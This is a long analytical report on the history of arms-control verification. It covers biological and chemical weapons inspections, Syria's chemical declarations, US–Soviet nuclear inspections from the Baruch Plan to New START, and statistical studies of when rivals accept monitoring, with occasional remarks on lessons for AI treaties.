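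The group reported in 1993 that no measure was sufficient by itself but that some combinations could be useful. If a plant declared that it made a veterinary vaccine, for example, visitors could check whether its fermenters, the tanks in which it grows microbes, suited that work. Auditors could then compare the amount of growth medium, the nutrients for the microbes, that the plant had bought with the number of doses it had sold. If it had bought enough for ten times as many doses, it would have to explain the surplus. UN inspectors used a similar comparison to show that Iraq had imported far more growth medium than its hospitals needed.

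Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 their chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. States would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would visit some of these at random, and could investigate a suspicious facility if a majority of its executive council agreed. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that further changes could not make it acceptable, and the talks never resumed.

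The American drug industry had opposed the draft because of the risk to trade secrets. A company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that produces a drug efficiently, and anyone who leaves with a few living cells can grow more. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American rejection to worries about proprietary information. Supporters replied that the hosts of routine visits would decide how much the visitors saw and could refuse to give samples. Drug companies already admit government safety inspectors, but those inspectors work for a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, not for an organisation that might employ people from a competitor's country.

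Biodefence raised a different worry, because a list of the diseases a country is studying also suggests which ones it cannot yet treat. Supporters of the protocol answered that secret biodefence is itself dangerous, because outsiders can't easily tell it from preparation for an attack. An example came in September 2001, when American newspapers revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from parts anyone could buy, and had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said the work was defensive, but they had left it out of the voluntary reports that treaty members exchange each year. If Russia had done the same, the United States would probably have called it a violation.

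American officials also argued the protocol would not catch cheats. A weapons programme can be small, its equipment is ordinary, and workers can sterilise a fermenter before an announced visit. The Nevada plant supports this objection too, since no foreign government seems to have noticed it. Supporters said the protocol should be compared with having no verification, and that even a modest risk of exposure might deter some governments.

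The negotiators could not fully resolve concerns about both secrecy and detection, because giving hosts more control over visits protected companies but made inspectors less likely to find anything. The objection that inspectors would miss violations is convincing for a programme the size of the Nevada plant but weaker for one with 52 sites. The protocol would have required the Soviet Union either to declare many of Biopreparat's institutes or to leave large, visible complexes off its list. The 1991 visitors became suspicious of such complexes within a few days, even though their hosts were deceiving them.

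### Biological talks in 2026

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on their agenda and set up a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the group's draft report but notes that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the passages on verification.

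By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but no paragraph binds any government until all of them accept the whole report. They have one more week of talks, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process could implode and leave members where they were in 2021.

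The talks will not create an inspectorate even if they succeed. The draft would establish one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. The August negotiations on verification were mostly about which topics future discussions should cover.

### How chemical inspections work

By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both admitted to holding tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and Iraq had used such weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens. Governments that were going to destroy stocks this large wanted to watch each other do it, whether or not anyone was hiding more. The chemical inspectorate grew out of that demand rather than the discovery of a secret programme.

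American chemical manufacturers also supported the treaty. They helped negotiators work out inspection rules and opened plants for trial visits. They wanted to distance their products from weapons. They also would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Drug companies had no comparable incentive to support the biological protocol.

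Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons and the factories that made them, and inspectors watch their destruction. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared by then, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

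Companies report to their own government if they handle more than a set amount of these chemicals, and the government reports to the OPCW. In a typical year inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites, usually with two to five days' notice. At a thiodiglycol plant they would compare purchases, production and sales to see whether any had gone missing, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can set their analytical equipment to report only whether a sample matches a chemical relevant to the treaty, so the company's other products stay secret. A similar test for anthrax would be less informative, because the bacterium also lives in soil.

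Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at a military base. Wasil and colleagues emphasise that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty.

Inspectors can land 12 hours after the OPCW notifies the accused state. Within 12 hours of their landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, a rule that might have caught the convoy carrying Iraq's magnets. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundaries, the host can keep the inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they land. The team then has up to 84 hours inside, under managed access.

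Four and a half days is much shorter than the 24 days in the Iranian nuclear deal, but still long enough to remove documents or a small amount of equipment.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has formally accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention. An accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence to name a site, and if inspectors found nothing there, the accused state could claim innocence. The accused state might also respond with a challenge of its own. Governments can usually avoid these risks by asking questions in private or imposing sanctions.

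The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there would be no record of it. A less favorable explanation for the lack of requests is that the procedure has gone unused for so long that a request would now look hostile, as with the IAEA's special inspections.

### Syria's two declarations

Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria joined to prevent those strikes. It acceded on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Ships carried the chemicals abroad in 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination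 of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries have since destroyed them all and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

Inspectors soon found that the declaration was incomplete. They have raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involve possibly large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Meanwhile the attacks continued. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, each of which led to American air strikes.

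The OPCW's first investigators in Syria could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint team with the United Nations began naming those responsible in 2016, but Russia ended its work the following year with a veto in the Security Council. OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to create their own investigation team. By January 2026 it had assigned blame in seven cases, Defence24 reports. It held the Syrian air force responsible for the first three, which were attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with Russia, China and Iran among those opposed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Assad's government still did not correct its declaration.

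Access improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the programme beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. Teams began visiting them in March 2025 and found traces of chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, which suggests that Syria kept them back in 2013 while handing over the rest of its arsenal.

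Syria amended its declaration in June to add another production facility. Its voting rights returned on 9 July (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*), although the inspectors' 19 questions were still open. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which Defence24 notes were empty. They were the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. In early November, according to Syria's state news agency, a team found what it believed was more production or weapons equipment (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

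Syria's new government has handed over tens of thousands of pages of records, but even a willing government may be unable to reconstruct everything its predecessor did. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because of Israeli air strikes. The war with Iran also forced inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks in the spring of 2026. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after Syria reported the site to the OPCW, and the army is investigating.

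A mass killing and the threat of air strikes brought inspectors to Syria within weeks, and they removed far more chemical agent than bombing could have safely destroyed. But eleven years of inspections under Assad did not uncover the rest. It was uncovered, like Syria's nuclear fuel, only under a new government that had no reason to protect the old one.

### Inspecting ordinary industry

The chemical treaty shows that governments can inspect a technology even when ordinary companies use it every day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes the difficulty of telling military work from civilian work and the risk that inspections will expose unrelated secrets. Both problems are worse in biology than in chemistry. Some biological agents are microscopic and have several legitimate uses, so finding nothing suspicious at a vaccine plant proves little, and a sample can reveal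 a company's most valuable strain. A chemical arsenal usually takes tonnes of material, which leaves purchase records, while someone with the right skills can grow a biological arsenal from a vial.

But technology does not explain the whole difference. The chemical industry wanted a treaty, while the drug industry did not. Both superpowers had chemical stocks to destroy, but one had already given up biological weapons and the other denied having any. Timing also mattered. The US Senate approved the chemical convention in April 1997, under Bill Clinton. The biological protocol was ready four years later, just after George W. Bush, who had a much lower opinion of such agreements, took office. Al Gore might have accepted it as president, perhaps with changes, but Clinton's officials had also been divided over the draft, and the Senate might have rejected it.

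With only two treaties, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. The treaties also influenced each other, since the protocol's negotiators borrowed from the chemical convention and drug companies had watched it come into force. Comparing more agreements would help, but few others cover weapons that private companies could make with their normal equipment.

We also can't judge how well a ban works by whether it has an inspectorate. Syria kept chemical weapons for eleven years while inspectors repeatedly visited the country. CBW Events argues that the biological treaty, despite its weaknesses, helped stop biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That may be right, but the Soviet programme went largely unrecognised for more than fifteen years under the same treaty.

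## The United States and the Soviet Union: inspection between equals

The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on every visit, because neither could force inspectors on the other as the Security Council later did to Iraq. Each suspected the other from the start of the nuclear age, but the first large-scale inspections of missile bases didn't take place until 1988, 42 years after the first American proposal for nuclear inspections.

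### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to a new UN commission that an international authority take charge of the dangerous stages of atomic energy everywhere. The idea came from an American panel that doubted whether inspectors could police national nuclear industries. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that inspection laid over uncontrolled national programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard". If only the international authority could run enrichment plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

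Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, made inspection compulsory and added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy atomic weapons first. He also objected that losing the veto would undermine the principle of unanimity among the five great powers, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

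Both plans required one side to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and stopped work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could check whether the Soviets were building any. Inspectors could have reported a violation under either plan, but they could not have restored what the first side had given up.

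Soviet officials knew that they looked bad opposing inspection. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a November 1946 cable in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Molotov suggested adding special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved two days later. Stalin gave up little by agreeing. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and the cables contain no sign that he meant to stop it. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

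A plan that kept the veto would probably have failed too. Truman would not disarm without guarantees, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly, which the Soviet Union ended three years later. War on the Rocks points out that some later treaties rested partly on both sides accepting parity, and that a race for AI may offer no such basis if the winner could expect a lasting monopoly.

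### Three inspections or seven

By the late 1950s both superpowers had large arsenals, and fallout from their tests was alarming people around the world. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to police a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists concluded a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Aircraft can collect radioactive particles far from an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion could pass for an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site and drill for radioactive debris.

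American officials first wanted twenty inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about a hundred such tremors. The United States had lowered its request to seven by 1963, and the Soviet Union offered three. If inspectors had picked tremors at random, seven inspections would have had a 7% chance of catching a single secret test, and three would have had a 3% chance. With ten secret tests, the chances of catching at least one would have been about one in two and one in four. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even so, both governments were relying mainly on the risk of being caught to deter cheating.

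After a series of American underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts also greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures, but the analysis was so secret that a review found the mistake only several years later. This secrecy helped to inflate the American demand for inspections.

According to Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960 and none in November 1961. In December 1962 it again offered two or three, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed was an American proposal. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department account, traces this belief to two informal conversations, with no interpreter present, between the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets came away thinking Dean had offered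 two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused all inspections. The negotiators turned at once to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because only they might have required on-site inspections.

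The number of inspections was probably not the main obstacle to a comprehensive treaty. Khrushchev called inspectors spies, and his suspicion had some basis, since President Dwight Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The American military chiefs wanted to keep testing in every environment, and their opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate even if the negotiators had agreed on five inspections.

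The later history of the test ban supports this view. Better instruments have resolved most of the technical objections of 1963. Scientists can now detect tests above one kiloton with high probability, and a comprehensive treaty of 1996 provides for on-site inspections. But political objections remain, and the treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

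### Counting from space

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the resulting quarrel ruined a summit meeting at which the two sides might have agreed on a partial test ban. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement known as SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both agreements let each country spy on the other from orbit but did not provide for inspectors.

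Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which Krepon reproduces, set three rules for national technical means. Each side would use its own to check compliance, would not interfere with the other's, and would not deliberately conceal things from them. The last rule did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. A government could therefore keep building submarines under a roof, but could not start covering new missile silos to hide them from satellites.

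These rules worked because the negotiators limited things that satellites could count, such as silos, which take a long time to dig and cannot move. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried or how many spare missiles were in a warehouse, so SALT I limited neither. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, used a counting rule for warheads. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them.

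Each side could take its doubts to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. In the 1970s American satellites spotted what looked like extra Soviet missile silos. Soviet officials explained that they were underground launch-control posts, and later images confirmed this. According to an official American commentary on the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the Danish Fredsakademiet, in every case the United States had raised by then, either the Soviet activity had stopped or further information had eased the concern. The commission could handle such questions as long as both governments wanted the agreements to survive.

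### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol" reports that it was ten storeys high and that builders had been working on it for several years. National technical means eventually detected the project, but satellites had missed its early stages despite its size.

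Radars that warn of incoming missiles can also guide the interceptors that shoot them down. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, where they would do little to help defend the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and dropped the qualification in February 1985. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space and complained about a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland.

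Both governments knew more than they admitted in public. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a secret CIA study of June 1986, which found that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning system. The Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. American officials continued to present it as a possible part of a nationwide missile defence. That December, Vitaly Katayev, an arms-control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, acknowledged in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty.

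In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who favoured openness, took members of the US Congress and journalists to the radar site, where the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. The following month the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to stop construction for a year, but the US secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted that the Soviets take the radar down. Soviet ministers then looked for something in return, and in July 1988 they offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

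They gave up this condition in September 1989. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo on the radar two years earlier.

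The rule about location was more useful than any judgement about the radar's purpose, because American officials could prove the violation with a map even though they were probably wrong about what the radar was for. The Soviet Union took six years after the radar was exposed to admit the violation, and the only visit in that time was by invitation. The case gave the United States no new right to inspect. It also slowed other agreements because, as Shevardnadze conceded, the radar had made American officials wary of signing them.

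### Inspectors at the missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations. Teams then checked the lists in baseline inspections, which began on 1 July 1988 and had to finish within 60 days. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections at 21 American sites.

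Over the next three years inspectors watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. Each side could also make twenty short-notice visits a year at first, falling to ten before the inspections ended in 2001. A team named the site it wanted to see only after landing at an agreed entry point. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, which left little time to hide a missile carried on a vehicle the size of a large lorry, possibly in view of satellites. By the early 1990s American inspectors had made 452 visits of all kinds and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

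Inspectors also lived beside one factory in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar to the SS-20's. Up to 30 Americans kept a round-the-clock check on what left the plant and could X-ray some of the missile canisters. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the United States had insisted on this kind of monitoring. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the X-ray machine, the managers at Votkinsk sent out several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. The two governments soon settled the dispute.

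The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, extended these methods to long-range weapons. The two sides signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads and included a 74-page protocol on inspections. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011, after fourteen months without inspections. It lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads, ended the monitoring at factory gates and allowed each side eighteen short-notice inspections a year.

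New START also let inspectors check the number of warheads on individual missiles. Suppose a base has fifty missiles and its commander declares four warheads on each. The inspectors choose one missile, and the crew removes its nose cone, covers each object inside and lets them count. The inspectors can check that there are four objects without seeing what a warhead looks like. If the commander had lied about ten of the fifty missiles, inspectors would have a one-in-five chance of detecting the lie with one inspection and about a two-in-three chance with five.

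Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems. That record is good, but it can't include undetected cheating. In the main known violation of the INF Treaty, Russia developed and deployed a banned cruise missile. The United States, relying on its own intelligence, first accused Russia publicly in 2014, thirteen years after the right to inspect had ended, and left the treaty in 2019. The inspections may therefore have deterred cheating while they lasted, but Russia may also have had less reason to cheat in the 1990s, when it could hardly afford the missiles it already had.

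### Why both sides agreed

Reciprocity made inspection easier to accept, but it also led the United States to ask for less of it. American negotiators had long called for the right to inspect any suspicious place. When the Soviets began to agree, American intelligence agencies and companies had to consider Soviet inspections of their own facilities, and in August 1987 the United States dropped the demand. Vaynman quotes Shultz telling colleagues in February 1988 that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against their effect on American security.

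The missiles were also easy to count, and a complete ban made verification easier still, because a single missile found after the deadline would be a violation. Intermediate-range missiles were a small part of either arsenal, so less was at stake if inspectors saw too much. Baker suggests it mattered that the two governments tried inspections on these weapons before applying them to long-range ones. "The tracks are already made," a Soviet general said in 1991 as START neared completion, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

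But missiles had been countable, and mutual inspection possible, for decades before Gorbachev came to power in 1985. His willingness to allow inspection was new. In July 1986, over the Soviet military's objections, he let an American environmental group set up seismic monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. That September, his government accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe. He had a separate reason to want the INF Treaty, because the American missiles that had arrived in West Germany in 1983 could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But those missiles do not explain why he also opened sites unrelated to the treaty, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar.

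Gorbachev's government still hesitated to show weakness, as Khrushchev had. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. Party officials refused after their staff warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. When Americans finally visited in July 1989, they found a failed project whose lasers were about as powerful as those used in ordinary industry.

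The INF talks also fit Vaynman's argument that upheaval inside a rival state can make a closely monitored deal worth the risk. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Political change explains the timing of the agreement better than suspicion alone. Suspicion had led the United States to demand inspections since 1946, but Soviet leaders did not agree to inspections on this scale until they had changed their own policy.

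The inspections also continued after the Soviet Union broke up. Six of the new states had INF sites on their territory, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the inspections of American sites among themselves.

### The end of New START

By early 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START. They paused inspections that March because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia announced that it would not admit inspectors for the time being, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own teams from reaching American sites. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty.

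President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. He said it was absurd for the United States to expect access to Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a base for nuclear-capable bombers in December. Iran later made a similar argument about its bombed nuclear sites, but Russia was in a much stronger position to refuse, since nobody could punish it through the Security Council and it had started the war in Ukraine.

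Russia and the United States both said they would keep to New START's limits on warheads and launchers, but during 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia most of the data the treaty required. Each government then had to judge the other's arsenal mainly from satellites and other intelligence, as in the 1970s, although satellites still could not count the warheads inside a missile. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The two governments had made no formal agreement to do so when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

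Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nothing had replaced New START. The United States and Russia still have hotlines and a 1988 agreement to notify each other of missile launches, but these are only confidence-building measures. Suspicion between the two countries has risen sharply since 2022. Over the same period they lost inspections, then data exchanges, and finally the treaty's own rules against interfering with the other side's satellites and hiding weapons from them.

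## What the data on arms-control agreements show

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large-scale inspections only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. One case isn't enough to tell whether political change usually matters this much, so researchers have compiled lists of arms-control agreements to see what the closely monitored ones have in common.

### Counting agreements

Vaynman's list starts in 1713, when France promised in the Peace of Utrecht to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk. It has about 225 entries, only somewhat more than the list of wars between states. She counts any written agreement that restrains the forces or military activities of possible enemies, even if it isn't a formal treaty. That includes weapons bans, demilitarised zones, confidence-building measures and terms that a victor imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles. It also includes agreements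 between fairly friendly countries, since an ally can become an enemy.

Monitoring varies widely across these agreements. Vaynman classes agreements as providing a low level of information if governments only report on themselves or notify each other of certain activities, and a high level if they provide for observers or inspectors. Her statistical tests cover pairs of states, including pairs that signed no agreement. A list of agreements alone could be misleading. For example, finding that new leaders had recently taken office before 60% of agreements would mean little if new leaders had also recently taken office in 60% of the years without one.

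### Upheaval and the two routes to agreement

Vaynman studies how sure a government is about its rival's incentive to cheat. In the simplest version of her argument, a government that puts the chance of a strong incentive at 90% or 10% has a firm view, and one that puts it at 50% is as uncertain as it can be. Upheaval inside the rival state, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests, moves a firm estimate towards 50%, because outsiders can't yet tell whether policy will change.

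Governments that had expected each other to behave, and had relied on informal restraint to save the cost of monitoring, respond by hedging. They write the rules down and add a light exchange of information. One of Vaynman's cases is the Lahore Declaration of February 1999. Relations between India and Pakistan had improved modestly earlier in the decade. Then each country elected a new government, and in 1998 both tested nuclear weapons. At Lahore they agreed, among other things, to notify each other of missile tests, but not to admit inspectors. Within a few months they were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir.

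When governments that had expected a rival to cheat come to think cheating is less likely, they risk an agreement, but only with heavy monitoring. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 points and would lose 20 if its rival cheated unnoticed. If it thinks the chance of cheating is 90%, an unmonitored deal is worth minus 17. Inspections might cut the loss from cheating to 4 points but expose secrets worth 2, leaving the deal at minus 4.6. If the chance of cheating falls to 50%, the deal is worth plus 1 with inspections and minus 5 without them.

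The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of this second route, and she finds that each side had doubts about the other. While Reagan's advisers argued about Gorbachev, Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos in late 1986 on Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the midterm elections and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

In the 2014 doctoral thesis behind the book, Vaynman tested the theory on agreements signed between 1816 and 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after she controlled for other factors. As she had predicted, the effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations. Vaynman (2026) describes the same two routes to agreement.

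This is the best statistical evidence on when rivals accept inspectors, but it depends on difficult judgements. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by 1999, and a researcher who put them among the pairs that expected cheating would count Lahore against the theory. The effect of uncertainty is also hard to separate from the effect of real change. Vaynman argues that the mere possibility of a new policy is enough to produce an agreement. But Gorbachev did change Soviet policy, and American negotiators may have responded to those changes rather than to their uncertainty about him. Upheavals that left policy unchanged would be a better test, because on her account they should also lead to agreements.

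Vaynman's theory gives little support to the claim that secrecy leads to inspection. Under the theory, intrusive monitoring becomes likely when a government that had been sure a rival was cheating becomes less sure, and the discovery of a hidden programme will seldom have that effect. If the government was unsure about the rival, the discovery pushes its estimate of the chance of cheating towards 90%, where the theory predicts no agreement. If the government trusted the rival, its estimate might rise from 10% to 50%, but then the theory predicts only a light exchange of information. Secrecy does create uncertainty about what weapons a rival has, but Vaynman's theory concerns uncertainty about what the rival wants.

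The theory applies less well where one side can dictate terms, as the Security Council did to Iraq. Iran is harder to explain, because its leaders had not changed when it accepted wider inspections in 2003. The threat of referral to the Security Council probably explains its acceptance better than any new doubt about Iran's intentions.

### After a violation

Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that exposing treaty violations often doesn't end existing cooperation. By their account, the Soviet Union violated SALT II by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and by encrypting data from missile tests, and it violated the ABM Treaty by building the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States still signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before the Soviets settled the dispute over the radar.

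Egel and Vaynman also doubt that rivals have to wait for good relations before pursuing arms control. SALT I and a 2002 US–Russian treaty came during calmer periods, but the INF talks took place during serious tension. In their view, governments don't need to trust a rival to keep its word, as long as they think the rival stands to gain from a deal.

These are selected examples, and there are counterexamples. The radar did slow other agreements, and the United States later left the INF Treaty over a Russian violation. It also cited Russian violations as its reason for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Egel and Vaynman consider that withdrawal a mistake because information from the flights had helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. A known violation evidently doesn't always prevent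 a later agreement, but these cases are too few to show how often it does.

### The Uppsala studies

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a separate database. According to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the database covers agreements since 1817, and the centre released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students to look for lessons for AI in the data. Its *AMC Data* page describes a two-day online "research sprint" with more than twenty teams. Their results appeared as short web articles and are best read as exploratory.

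*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements by their strongest form of oversight. The categories, from strongest to weakest, are verified compliance, self-reporting, consultation and no oversight. Almost 40% of the agreements had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

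That sudden stop partly reflects how the team counted. Dozens of countries brought an Additional Protocol into force during the 2000s, but the Protocols all follow the 1997 model, so the count omits the largest expansion of inspection in that decade. The team is right that the two largest nuclear powers built much less after the 1990s.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, examines whether governments put stronger verification on more dangerous weapons. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. It gives the most weight, 2.0 each, to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access. It gives 1.5 each to whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them, and to how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and any provisions for national technical means count for less.

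| Agreement | Score | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Short-notice inspections, data exchange |
| New START | 56.8 | Short-notice inspections, data exchange |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | Inspections, monitoring at factory gates |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | IAEA monitoring and inspections |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | Observation flights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Consultation, complaints to the Security Council |
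| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | Inspection of any station at any time |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | Observation, then consultation |

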